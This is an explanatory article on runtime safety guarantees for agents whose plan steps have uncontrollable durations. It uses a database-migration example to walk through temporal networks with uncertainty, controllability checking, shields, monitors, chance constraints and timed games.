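# Runtime safety guarantees for AI agents whose plans face uncertain delays

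## What is a runtime guarantee when nobody controls how long each step takes?

A runtime safety guarantee is a proof that a system will not cause a specified harm while it runs. The proof covers every run allowed by a mathematical model of what the system and its surroundings can do. Such proofs are hard to get for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by repeatedly acting and observing the results. One reason is that an agent usually decides when a step begins, but when it ends depends on a network, a disk, a road or the weather.

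A standard example, from *Strong Temporal Planning with Uncontrollable Durations* (Cimatti, Do and colleagues, 2017), is a planetary rover that must drive somewhere and must transmit its data while a receiving satellite is in view. The drive time depends on the terrain, so a plan that assumes a quick drive can miss the satellite. A software agent that waits for a file transfer before its next step has the same problem on a smaller scale.

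### A database move

Suppose an agent has to move a live database from an old server to a new one. It starts copying the data at minute 0, and from then on four rules apply:

- The copy takes between 10 and 30 minutes. The agent can neither hurry it nor slow it down.
- The switch-over, the step that sends users to the new server, may not start before the copy ends, and it must start within 5 minutes after the copy ends. (Any later and the copy is too stale to use.)
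- The switch-over takes between 2 and 6 minutes, again outside the agent's control.
- The switch-over must finish by minute 40.

The run contains four events. The two starts are controllable because the agent decides when they happen. The two ends are uncontrollable because the agent can observe them but cannot cause them. The ranges of 10 to 30 minutes and 2 to 6 minutes are the duration bounds, the shortest and longest times the model allows a step to take. An uncontrollable delay is a duration whose bounds are all the agent knows about it beforehand.

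Papers in this field often say that "the environment" chooses such a delay. This means a proof must hold for the worst value within the bounds, as if an opponent had picked it.

The bounds are assumptions, and designers often leave such assumptions unstated. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), a collection of engineering advice, cites network file systems, where operations that programmers had assumed to be fast became very slow or never finished. It advises that a specification must mention any outside resource that can fail or perform badly. The database model does this crudely, with two numbers for each step.

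### Plan, schedule and strategy

A plan is an ordered set of steps, such as "copy the data, then switch over," and may include start times. A fixed schedule is a plan that sets the start time of every step in advance. A strategy is a rule for deciding what to do next, and when, based on everything the agent has observed so far.

Terminology varies between papers. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) defines a "time-triggered plan" as a set of triples, each with an action, its start time and its duration. This is a schedule in the sense used here. Cimatti and colleagues use the same triples but leave the duration blank wherever the agent cannot control it. They call a plan "strong" if its fixed start times work for every combination of delays within the bounds.

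The database move has no strong plan. Let *s* be the minute at which a fixed schedule starts the switch-over, and let *e* be the minute at which the copy ends. The second rule requires

*e* ≤ *s* ≤ *e* + 5.

The switch-over must therefore start by minute 15 if the copy ends at minute 10, but no earlier than minute 30 if the copy ends at minute 30. A schedule has to commit to one value of *s* before anyone knows *e*, and no value satisfies both conditions. A fixed start works only if the window for starting the switch-over is at least as wide as the span of possible end times for the copy. Here the window is 5 minutes and the span is 20.

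Fixed schedules work more often than this example might suggest. Cimatti and colleagues report that Mars rover operators assume every drive takes its maximum time and let the rover wait if it arrives early, because waiting does little harm. The same approach would work for the database without the 5-minute limit, since the switch-over could always start at minute 30 and would finish by minute 36. According to the paper, strong plans usually exist unless a problem has many intricate limits of both kinds, "no earlier than" and "no later than", though one such pair is enough to rule them out here. Where a strong plan does exist, a person can read and check it, and it can be followed without recomputing anything, which matters for a spacecraft that may have no chance to do so while entering orbit.

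The agent can solve the database move with a simple strategy of starting the switch-over as soon as the copy ends. The copy ends by minute 30 and the switch-over takes at most 6 minutes, so the job finishes by minute 36, with 4 minutes to spare. The agent only needs to observe when the copy ends, without knowing in advance how long the switch-over will take.

An agent that used the full 5 minutes of grace would obey the second rule but could still break the fourth, because 30 + 5 + 6 = 41. The agent can safely start at any time from *e* until *e* + 5 or minute 34, whichever comes first.

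A plan is dynamically controllable if some strategy can meet every time limit using only the delays observed so far. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) proved in *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty* that this property is tractable to check, a result they describe as unexpected.

Observation matters more as plans get longer, because delays add up. Three such copies in a row could end anywhere between minute 30 and minute 90. A schedule fixed at the outset must allow for that whole 60-minute range before the next step starts. An agent that observes when each copy ends deals with only one delay at a time, although a deadline for the whole job must still allow for the total.

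### Why a deadline requires action

The rules of the database move are safety properties, which informally are requirements that something bad never happens. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) takes its formal definition from earlier work by Alpern and Schneider. It treats a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. The property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it, so a violation always shows at a definite moment in the run.

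"The switch-over eventually finishes" fails this test because, however long the wait has been, the switch-over might still finish later, so the requirement is never definitely broken. With a deadline of 40 minutes, the violation is final if the switch-over is still running when minute 40 passes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), can therefore list "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property for a drone, next to the more obvious rule against collisions.

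So a prohibition and a deadline belong to the same formal class, but they require very different behavior from an agent. An agent that does nothing will never start the switch-over too early, but it will break the 5-minute rule as soon as the fifth minute after the copy has passed. Stopping the machine when in doubt, a common engineering response, protects against the first kind of violation but can cause the second.

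Basin and colleagues made this difference precise for guards that watch a system and can only halt it. Their first example policy forbids a login for at least 3 time units after a failure. A guard can enforce it by blocking login attempts until enough clock ticks have passed. The second policy requires a delivery within 3 time units after each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, one could still arrive in time, so the guard has no grounds to halt the system. The fourth tick then breaks the policy, and the guard can observe ticks but cannot prevent them. Both policies are safety properties in the standard sense, but this kind of guard can enforce only the first.

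Enforcing a deadline requires a component that can act. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that can suppress or delay a system's events, and can insert an event just before time runs out if the system has not produced one. The enforcer can add to the output it has already released but cannot take any of it back. In the database move, an enforcer would start the switch-over if the agent had not done so by the last safe moment, which is minute 34 or 5 minutes after the copy ends, whichever is earlier. Minute 39 would be too late, because the switch-over takes at least 2 minutes even when the enforcer starts it.

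### Proofs, probabilities and test scores

People use the word "safe" for at least three kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The strongest assurance is a proof that covers every run the model allows, and the word "guarantee" is best kept for this. Panjkovic and colleagues show how strict it is with an industrial process that must include two work steps of 20 time units each. Between the steps, a part has to cool, which takes either 10 units of waiting or a separate cooling action of 2 units. Once the process has run for more than 50 units, the equipment *may* enter a bad state. One candidate plan does the first work step from 1 to 21 and the second from 32 to 52, then ends the process at 55. Many runs of this plan could succeed, but the verifier rejects it because in at least one possible run, which a few tests might miss, the equipment reaches the bad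 state at time 53.

A weaker guarantee bounds the probability of failure. Könighofer and colleagues recommend it where planning for the worst case is hopeless. If a sensor occasionally breaks, for example, assuming that it never fails is too optimistic, but assuming that it always fails leaves the agent nothing useful to do. In their example, a risky action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent may take the risky action only once, because taking it twice raises the risk to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

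A probabilistic guarantee should state how many steps it covers. If each database move has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred moves is about 63%. The proof about the database move assumes only that the copy takes between 10 and 30 minutes. A probabilistic bound also requires the likelihood of each duration, and a wrong distribution makes the bound wrong even when the two extremes are right.

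The third kind is a success rate measured in tests. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to schedule tasks whose steps take different amounts of time and can run in parallel. On problems with 100 steps, their best method produced a correct plan 83% of the time. A plan counted as correct only if it also had the shortest possible total time, so some of the failures may have been slower plans that broke no rule. The task descriptions stated how long each step takes, so the score doesn't measure how well the method handles delays that only become known during execution.

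An agent that fails 6% of the time has about a 1 in 22 chance of getting through fifty independent trials without a failure. A perfect score on fifty trials is therefore only weak evidence against a 6% failure rate, and it is no evidence about conditions the trials left out.

A proof shows that a strategy meets a requirement within a model, but the model or the requirement can be wrong. Könighofer and colleagues stress that if the model omits something relevant to safety, the protection built on it cannot prevent the resulting harm. As for the requirement, *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* states that nobody can prove that a specification is what its author wanted, because there is no further standard to judge it against.

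### Before, during and alongside execution

Before execution, engineers can verify an existing strategy or synthesise one, which means having an algorithm compute it from the model together with a proof that it works. For problems with clocks, the usual tool is the timed game, in which the agent and its environment are opposing players.

A shield is a component, computed from a model, that can intervene at each action while an agent runs, blocking or replacing unsafe actions. If the agent tried to start the switch-over at minute 12 with the copy still going, a shield would block the command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early statement of the method, points out that a shield does not depend on the details of the agent's learning algorithm, so the agent can be opaque. The shield does need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, which the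 paper describes as the method's main drawback and as unavoidable.

A runtime monitor reads events as they occur and reports whether a property has been violated. It does not influence the execution, as *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) specifies. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, contrasts monitoring with model checking, which automatically examines every execution of a model in advance. A monitor checks only the current execution, and can do so even without a reliable model of the system. The drawback is that its verdict can be "not yet known" as well as true or false.

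A monitor can reach a verdict sooner if it has a model of the system. Suppose the switch-over must finish by minute 40. Without a model, the monitor has to wait until the switch-over finishes or the deadline passes. In Bollig's treatment, a monitor with a model may report "true" as soon as every run consistent with its observations satisfies the property, and "false" as soon as none does. In the database move, the switch-over takes 2 to 6 minutes. If it starts by minute 34, the monitor can report success immediately, because even a 6-minute switch-over will finish in time. If minute 38 passes and the switch-over hasn't started, the monitor can report failure 2 minutes before the deadline. If the switch-over starts between those times, the monitor can't reach a verdict yet.

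The early "false" lets an operator warn users, but it comes too late to prevent the move from failing. The early "true" depends entirely on the upper bound of 6 minutes. If a switch-over that starts at minute 33 takes 9 minutes, it will finish at minute 42, and the monitor's "true" will have been wrong.

### Learned planners and tool calls

A learned planner chooses its next step based on its training rather than by calculating over an explicit model of the task. Some learned planners use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and observations, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for behaviour that earns as much expected reward as possible. Könighofer and colleagues note that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee during or after training. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and penalties for unsafe actions discourage them without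 ruling them out.

The other family consists of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using them. As a planner, the model reads a description of the task and writes the sequence of actions itself. As a formaliser, it translates the description into a formal problem for a solver, a conventional program that searches for a plan. The solver's answer is only as good as the translation. If the model omits the 5-minute rule when translating the database task, the solver can return a schedule that starts the switch-over at minute 30, along with a correct proof that the schedule meets every rule the solver received.

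A learned planner may well find the right strategy for the database move, since "switch over when the copy finishes" is a fairly obvious rule. An agent that always follows this rule is as safe as one whose strategy comes with a proof. But we have no reason to be sure that a learned planner will follow it in every run, including untested ones.

A language-model agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests to an outside system such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. As with the steps above, the agent controls when it sends a request, but the outside system determines when the response arrives. For a long job like the copy, the first response may confirm only that the job has begun, so the agent has to keep checking whether it is done. An agent that checks every 5 minutes may not learn that the copy has finished until almost 5 minutes later. If the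 copy took the full 30 minutes, a delay that long would exceed the 4 minutes the strategy had to spare.

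## Which plans can be carried out whatever the delays turn out to be?

Adding two worst cases by hand is enough to find the 4 spare minutes in the database move. In a plan with dozens of steps, the limits form many overlapping chains, and the chain that fails may include steps that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore write the limits as a graph and use an algorithm to search it for conflicts.

### Time limits as a graph

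A simple temporal network is a set of time points, the moments when events happen, with limits on the gaps between them. Each limit has the form *Y* − *X* ≤ *c*, meaning *Y* happens at most *c* minutes after *X*. A negative *c* sets a minimum gap. If the copy starts at *A* and ends at *C*, then "the copy takes at least 10 minutes" becomes *A* − *C* ≤ −10.

Let *S* be the start of the switch-over and *F* its finish. Seven limits then describe the database move:

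- *C* − *A* ≤ 30 and *A* − *C* ≤ −10 (the copy takes 10 to 30 minutes)
- *C* − *S* ≤ 0 and *S* − *C* ≤ 5 (the switch-over starts within 5 minutes after the copy ends)
- *F* − *S* ≤ 6 and *S* − *F* ≤ −2 (the switch-over takes 2 to 6 minutes)
- *F* − *A* ≤ 40 (everything finishes by minute 40)

The network is consistent if an agent that could choose all four times, including the two ends, would be able to meet every limit. We can test this by drawing each limit *Y* − *X* ≤ *c* as an arrow from *X* to *Y* with length *c*. The limits along a path add up, so a loop with a negative total, called a negative cycle, would mean that an event happens before itself. *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) states the standard result that a network is consistent if and only if its graph has no negative cycle.

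Moving the deadline to minute 11 creates such a cycle. The limits *F* − *A* ≤ 11, *S* − *F* ≤ −2, *C* − *S* ≤ 0 and *A* − *C* ≤ −10 add up to 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The two steps need at least 12 minutes, one more than the deadline allows. With the real deadline of 40, the same cycle has length 28 and causes no conflict. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, either finds a negative cycle or produces a valid set of times.

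But the agent can't choose the two ends, so a simple temporal network with uncertainty (STNU) separates what the agent must achieve from what the environment determines. It replaces the limits on an uncontrollable duration with a contingent link, written (*A*, 10, 30, *C*) for the copy. The environment determines when *C* happens, between 10 and 30 minutes after *A*, and the agent learns of *C* only when it occurs. The second contingent link in the database move is (*S*, 2, 6, *F*). The other three limits are requirements on the agent's strategy.

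Consistency is too weak a test for an STNU. A network can be consistent only because the copy *might* take 12 minutes.

### Strong, dynamic and weak controllability

The right test depends on when the agent learns the durations. The literature has three versions:

- A network is strongly controllable if it has a strong plan, in which the agent's events have fixed times.
- A network is dynamically controllable if it has a strategy that relies only on the delays observed so far. If two runs have looked identical up to now, the strategy must do the same thing in both.
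- A network is weakly controllable if, for every combination of durations, some set of times would have worked. The agent may need to know all the durations in advance to find it.

Strong controllability implies dynamic controllability, which implies weak controllability. The database move is dynamically but not strongly controllable, because it has a working strategy but no strong plan.

An agent can ruin a plan before it has observed anything, so reacting to events isn't always enough. In an example from Hunsberger and Posenato, a technician's shift starts at 9:00. The drive to a client takes 20 to 40 minutes and the repair takes 30 to 90. The repair must start within 10 minutes of arrival, take place between 10:00 and noon, and end within 135 minutes of departure. A technician who leaves at 9:00 could arrive at 9:20 and would then have to start the repair by 9:30, before the 10:00 limit.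 The network is dynamically controllable, but the technician must leave between 9:30 and 9:50 to be sure of meeting every later limit.

The database move could also require that a notice go out to users 5 to 10 minutes before the copy ends. If the copy will end at minute 10, the notice must go out between minutes 0 and 5, and if it will end at minute 30, between minutes 20 and 25. There is a suitable time for every possible duration, so the plan is weakly controllable.

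The plan is not dynamically controllable. The agent has to send the notice while the copy is still running, when it knows only that the copy hasn't ended. At minute 5, it can't tell a 10-minute copy from a 30-minute one. Sending the notice by then violates the rule if the copy takes 30 minutes, and waiting longer violates it if the copy takes 10.

Whether a plan is controllable depends on what the agent can observe as well as on how long the steps take. Here, better information would help, but a better planner would not. Suppose the copying tool reports when it starts final verification, and the copy takes 3 to 20 minutes before that report and 7 to 10 minutes after it. The total still lies between 10 and 30 minutes, but the agent can satisfy the rule in every run by sending the notice within 2 minutes of the report.

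If a plan is only weakly controllable, the agent must know the durations before it can choose a schedule. Weak controllability is also harder to check than dynamic controllability. The problem is co-NP-hard, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

### How a checking algorithm finds the conflict

An algorithm that checks dynamic controllability also searches for negative cycles, but it uses different arrows for contingent links. In the ordinary graph, the copy had an arrow of length 30 from *A* to *C* and one of length −10 back, because the agent could choose any duration from 10 to 30. An STNU graph has an arrow of length 10 from *A* to *C*, for the case where the copy takes its shortest time, and one of length −30 back, for the case where it takes its longest. A strategy has to work in both cases. The two arrows are called the lower-case and upper-case edges, after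 their labels.

The two edges of one link cannot simply go into the same cycle, since a single copy cannot be both the shortest and the longest. The algorithms use rules about which arrows may combine. Hunsberger and Posenato (2021), in *A note on speeding up DC-checking for STNUs*, describe a procedure that Paul Morris published in 2006. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Take the lower-case edge of one contingent link, such as the copy's edge from *A* to *C* with length 10.
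2. Starting from *C*, follow ordinary and upper-case edges while the running total stays at zero or above. Never use the upper-case edge of the same link.
3. When the total drops below zero, add a new arrow from *A* to the point reached. Its length is the link's shortest duration plus the total. It expresses a limit that every strategy must respect in case this step finishes early.
4. Do this for every link, and repeat the whole round as many times as there are links, because one new arrow may make others possible.
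5. Set the lower-case edges aside and run Bellman-Ford on the rest. A negative cycle means that no strategy exists. If there is none, the network is dynamically controllable.

In the database move without the notice, the procedure adds nothing. An arrow of length 5 leads from *C* to *S*, and one of length 0 leads back, so the total never becomes negative. The final check finds the cycle from *A* to *F* to *S* to *C* and back to *A*. Its length, 40 − 6 + 0 − 30 = 4, is the number of spare minutes.

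The notice, *N*, adds two arrows to the graph. One runs from *C* to *N* with length −5, because the notice must precede the end of the copy by at least 5 minutes. The other runs from *N* to *C* with length 10, because the notice can precede the end by at most 10 minutes. Step 3 then adds an arrow from *A* to *N* with length 10 − 5 = 5, so the notice must go out by minute 5. The final check finds the cycle from *A* to *N* to *C* and back to *A*, with length 5 + 10 − 30 = −15.

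The same cycle shows what went wrong. Its last two arrows combine into an arrow from *N* to *A* with length −20, so while the copy is still running, the notice must wait until minute 20. But the notice must also go out by minute 5, which is 15 minutes too early.

Such a derived limit is called a "wait", which means that an event may not happen before a certain time unless a particular uncontrollable event happens first. In the database move, the switch-over may not start before minute 30 unless the copy finishes first. An ordinary minimum of 30 minutes would be wrong, because after a 10-minute copy the switch-over has to start by minute 15. When a wait is no longer than the shortest possible duration of the step, the uncontrollable event can't happen before the wait expires, so the algorithm can turn the wait into an ordinary limit.

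### From a proof to a running agent

Most checking algorithms can prove that a strategy exists but don't supply one. Writing out the whole strategy typically takes exponential space because it has to cover every combination of durations. The usual solution is to add derived limits and waits to the network until it is dispatchable, meaning that a very simple program can execute it without looking ahead.

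*Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (2011) describes an early program of this kind. It immediately starts any event that has reached its latest permitted time. Otherwise, it may start any event whose predecessors have occurred and whose waits have expired or no longer apply. If it has nothing to start, it lets time advance and updates the remaining limits whenever an uncontrollable event occurs.

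The newer executor in Hunsberger and Posenato keeps a time window for each controllable event. At each turn, it either waits for an uncontrollable event or commits to a conditional instruction, "if nothing happens before time *t*, start this event at *t*." In the database move, starting the copy at minute 0 activates the wait that holds the switch-over until minute 30. The deadline and the 6-minute maximum mean the switch-over must start by minute 34. If the copy ends at minute 17, the executor discards the wait and the window becomes 17 to 22. If the copy ends at minute 30, the window is 30 to 34. Any start time within the window is safe, so the operator can add a preference for early or late starts without a new proof.

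For years researchers had argued only informally that a dispatchable network would always run successfully. Hunsberger and Posenato later proved that a network is dispatchable exactly when every run of their executor meets all the limits, for all durations within the bounds. The proof assumes that the agent reacts instantly to what it observes, which a real agent can't do.

Algorithms for building these networks have had errors. Fewer arrows mean less work during execution, so the goal is a dispatchable network with as few arrows as possible. One published algorithm was supposed to find the smallest such network in time proportional to *n*³, but Hunsberger and Posenato (2025), in *A Better Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form*, report that it was incomplete and offer a replacement. Such a guarantee depends on whether the algorithm and its code are correct, as well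 as on the duration bounds. Testing the resulting network separately would catch some of these mistakes.

### What a check costs

The checking method that Morris, Muscettola and Vidal published in 2001 was pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time could grow with the size of the numbers in the network as well as the number of events. So expressing the same plan in milliseconds instead of minutes could make the check slower.

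Later work removed this dependence. According to *Classical Dynamic Controllability* (2014), an algorithm from 2005 ran in O(*n*⁵) time, where *n* is the number of time points, and Morris's 2006 procedure reduced this to O(*n*⁴). This notation describes how the worst-case running time grows with *n*, ignoring constant factors. The same paper showed that the 2001 method also runs in O(*n*⁴) time if it stops a little earlier. In 2014, Morris reduced the running time to O(*n*³).

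The best known bound comes from Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi (2018), in *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*. It is

O(*mn* + *k*²*n* + *kn* log *n*),

where *m* is the number of limits and *k* is the number of contingent links. Their algorithm works backwards from each upper-case edge, so it needs a number of shortest-path searches proportional to *k*, whereas earlier methods needed a number proportional to *n*. The difference matters when few steps are uncertain and each event has only a few limits. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, and *k* in proportion to its square root, the bound becomes O(*n*²). For a network of 10,000 events, *n*² is 10,000 times smaller than *n*³.

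In their 2021 report, Hunsberger and Posenato made the algorithm about ten times faster in practice, mostly by adding far fewer arrows to the graph. The worst-case bound stayed the same, and they don't expect anyone to improve it. Bhargava and Williams offer a faster check for when every bound in the network is a whole number, in *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking in Temporal Networks with Integer Bounds*.

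Standard checkers give only a yes or a no, but a planner whose plan fails the check will want to know which limits to change. Hunsberger and Posenato (2025) add an algorithm that returns the cycle that caused the failure, within the same time bound as the fastest check. The cycle can pass through the same arrows repeatedly, in the worst case exponentially many times, so the algorithm must store it in compressed form.

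The cycle for the notice fell short by 15 minutes. To make up the difference, the operator could allow the notice to go out up to 25 minutes before the copy ends, or could buy a faster and steadier connection that narrows the copy time to a range of 5 minutes. Li, Maris and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Repair Problems on Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, study the second kind of repair, in which someone negotiates tighter bounds on an outside process. This repair works only if the process itself changes along with the bounds in the model.

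Akmal, Ammons and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Degrees of Controllability in Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, propose a measure of how far a network is from being controllable. If the notice is sent at minute 10, the rule is met only if the copy ends between minutes 15 and 20, which is a quarter of the possible range. A checker would reject this plan, but it would also reject one that fails for only a hundredth of the range. A measure of degree can distinguish the two.

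### What the network leaves out

An STNU has a fixed set of steps, and every event in it happens in every run. It cannot express choices, retries or limits on shared resources, which real plans often include. For example, the agent might choose between copying the data over the network and restoring a backup. It might run a checksum, which tests whether the copied data match the original, and start again if the test fails. Two databases might share a connection that can carry only one copy at a time.

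Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi (2012), in *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty*, added observations with true-or-false results to the model. In their conditional networks, some events and limits apply only after certain results. Business processes and medical treatments motivated the extension. Disjunctive networks allow limits joined by "or." They can express the shared connection as "copy 1 ends before copy 2 starts, or copy 2 ends before copy 1 starts," but they don't track quantities such as disk space.

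*Dynamic controllability via Timed Game Automata* (Cimatti, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that needs both features, a hospital emergency room. A new patient gets a heart examination of 5 to 20 minutes and a neurological one of 5 to 10 minutes, in either order but not at the same time. The treatment then depends on whether the case is an emergency and whether the patient is over 70. Once the case is found to be an emergency, treatment must end 7 to 14 minutes later for a younger patient and 10 to 25 minutes later for an older one. A safe strategy has to set the order of the examinations before anyone knows which treatment will follow. The paper gave the first method that always finds the right answer for networks with all these features, by translating them into timed games.

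Observations and "or" limits make a plan's controllability harder to check. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) proved the result in its title for networks with observations but no uncontrollable durations. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) proved that the check is also PSPACE-complete for networks that combine uncontrollable durations with observations, "or" limits, or both. So adding a single checksum or shared connection to a plain STNU can move the check into a harder class, but adding the other feature as well doesn't move it any further.

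These are worst-case results, so a small workflow may still be easy to check, but they mean that nobody can guarantee a quick answer for every large branching plan.

### When the planner must also choose the steps

All these methods start from a known set of events. A planner also has to find the actions, which Cimatti and colleagues note makes the problem much harder. In their version, strong temporal planning with uncontrollable durations, the task is to find a strong plan that reaches a given goal. In such a plan, a later step can rely on the copy still running only until minute 10 and on its being complete only from minute 30, with neither assumption allowed in between.

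The paper presents two methods. The first searches through possible orders of events without fixing their times, and tests each order with a solver for simple temporal networks with uncertainty (STNUs), which can include durations the planner doesn't control. Existing planners did something similar with ordinary temporal networks, but the paper shows that simply replacing those networks with STNUs can make a planner accept unsafe plans. The second method translates the problem into one in which the planner controls every duration, so that an ordinary temporal planner can solve it. To make up for the lost uncertainty, the translation adds conditions and effects that apply partway through an action.

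Cimatti and colleagues tested both methods on a large collection of existing planning problems, to which they added uncontrollable durations. The two methods often succeeded on different problems, so the researchers recommend running both together. A preliminary step that replaces some uncertain durations with their worst case added almost no overhead and greatly helped both methods on some problems.

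Plans with fixed start times cannot solve problems like the database move. An older planner, IxTeT, instead produced dynamically controllable networks, which work for some problems that have no strong plan. Cimatti and colleagues accept this advantage but argue that such plans are harder to generate and need a more capable executor.

*Disjunctive Temporal Refinement Planning with Variable Action Duration and Execution Makespan Bounds* (Gardone and Cardona-Rivera, 2026) adds lower and upper limits on the plan's total time. In its food delivery example, a late delivery spoils, but an early one may reach a store that has no room for it. The executing agent guarantees only that each action will stay within its duration limits, and a valid plan must have no potential violation at any point. The paper compares this task to a form of temporal planning that is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE allows exponential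 memory and includes harder problems than PSPACE does.

Gardone and Cardona-Rivera tested their planner, Titan, on modified versions of four domains from a 2002 planning competition: Depots, DriverLog, Rovers and Satellite. They first had Titan look for the shortest total time for each problem, then required plans within 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 time units around or below it. Across all four domains and ten time limits, the "overtime critical" search strategy solved 433 cases, compared with 320 for "time-last," which leaves the timing of actions until the end. Much of the gap came from Rovers (173 against 127), while the two strategies were nearly even on Satellite (72 against 71).

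Neither strategy was consistently faster. On Depots with a margin of 2, the first strategy took about 68 times as long as the second, but it solved four problems and the second solved three. On DriverLog with a margin of 1, the second took almost nine times as long as the first. The paper does not give the number of problems attempted in each setting, so success rates can't be calculated. The first strategy also reported "no solution" in 27 cases, but according to the paper, its solver may have missed solutions.

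Gardone and Cardona-Rivera's three-page abstract describes the task as reasoning about two networks, one in which every action takes its minimum time and one in which every action takes its maximum. In general, checking these two extremes is not enough. Suppose two copies start together, each takes 10 to 30 minutes, and they must end within 5 minutes of each other. They end together if both take 10 minutes or both take 30, but they end 20 minutes apart if one takes 10 and the other takes 30. The abstract doesn't prove that Titan rules out such mixed cases, so its results are better evidence about search speed than about safety.

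### Durations without a longest value

Every method so far needs a maximum duration for each step. Many processes have no obvious maximum, since a network transfer, for example, can always take a little longer. Gao, Popowski and Boerkoel (2020), in *Dynamic Control of Probabilistic Simple Temporal Networks*, argue that probability distributions, possibly with no upper limit, describe many real problems better. But if a copy can take arbitrarily long, no strategy can guarantee meeting a 40-minute deadline.

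A chance constraint replaces the worst case with a permitted risk. The strategy no longer has to meet every limit in all runs. It has to satisfy

P(all limits hold) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the acceptable probability of failure, such as 0.01.

Suppose that copy times follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, and that switch-over times follow one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, their sum has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. An agent that switches over as soon as the copy ends then misses the 40-minute deadline about once in 1,200 runs. The old bounds rule out a 33-minute deadline because their worst case is 36 minutes, but the agent would meet it in about 96% of runs. With chance constraints, the planner doesn't have to give up a useful plan because two rare delays might coincide.

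One way to check a chance constraint is to cut off the tails of each distribution, test the resulting STNU, and count every run outside the bounds as a failure. This is safe but can greatly overestimate the risk. With the original bounds of 10 to 30 and 2 to 6 minutes, both durations fall within range in only about 91% of runs, so the method would certify a failure risk of at most about 9%, when the true risk is below 0.1%. Most of the excluded runs succeed anyway, because a step was unusually fast or one slow step was offset by the other.

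To use a chance constraint, the planner needs to know how the durations are related as well as how each one is distributed. An overloaded network might slow both the copy and the switch-over. If the two durations rose and fell in perfect step, the agent would miss the 40-minute deadline about once in 260 runs instead of once in 1,200, even though each duration's own distribution would be unchanged. A chance constraint also doesn't account for the size of a failure, so a switch-over that finishes a minute late counts the same as one that finishes an hour late.

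Accepting some risk doesn't make every plan workable either. With the same distribution of copy times, the best time to send the notice is 12.5 minutes after the copy starts, but this falls within the required 5 to 10 minutes before the end in only about 38% of runs. The agent still doesn't know when the copy will finish. Cimatti and colleagues found that the probabilistic planners available in 2017 either covered only some of the possible situations or struggled with larger problems.

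## How is a safe strategy computed from a model with clocks?

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks. It describes what may happen next and when, and unlike an STNU, it can represent a copy that fails and has to start again. If the agent controls some of the automaton's moves and the environment controls the rest, the automaton becomes a timed game, and an algorithm can search for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

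### The database move as a timed game

The machine for the database move has five locations, or stages that a run can be in: Copying, Copied, Switching, Done and Broken. A run enters Broken when it violates a rule. Two clocks count minutes. Clock *t* shows the time since the run started. Clock *x* also starts at zero, but it resets when the copy ends and again when the switch-over starts.

An edge is a possible move from one location to another. It can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the move happens, and it can reset clocks to zero. The game has five edges:

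| Move | Who decides | Guard | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying → Copied (the copy ends) | environment | *x* ≥ 10 | *x* |
| Copied → Switching (the switch-over starts) | agent | *x* ≤ 5 | *x* |
| Copied → Broken (the copy is too stale) | environment | *x* > 5 | none |
| Switching → Done (the switch-over ends) | environment | *x* ≥ 2 and *t* ≤ 40 | none |
| Switching → Broken (the deadline has passed) | environment | *t* > 40 | none |

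A location can also have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the run stays there. Copying has the invariant *x* ≤ 30 and Switching has *x* ≤ 6. Guards therefore set minimum durations, and invariants set maximum durations. Copying has no edge that starts the switch-over, so no strategy for this game can start it too early.

Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, define a timed automaton as a tuple

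(*L*, ℓ₀, *Act*, *X*, *E*, *Inv*).

Here *L* is the set of locations, ℓ₀ the location where every run begins, *Act* the set of actions, *X* the set of clocks, *E* the set of edges, and *Inv* the function that gives each location its invariant. An edge (ℓ, *g*, *a*, *Y*, ℓ′) means that action *a* can take the run from ℓ to ℓ′ if guard *g* holds, resetting the clocks in *Y*. A timed game also divides *Act* into controllable actions, which belong to the agent, and uncontrollable ones.

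The state of a run is its location and current clock readings, such as "Copied, *t* = 17, *x* = 0." From any state, either time passes and all the clocks advance equally, or a move happens, which takes no time. Clock readings are real numbers, so even this small game has infinitely many states.

### What counts as winning

*UPPAAL-Tiga* (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007) describes a widely used tool for solving timed games, in which the agent can have two kinds of objective. In a safety game, the agent must keep the run out of a set of bad states, while in a reachability game it must bring the run to a set of goal states. Either way, it has to succeed regardless of which uncontrollable actions occur and when.

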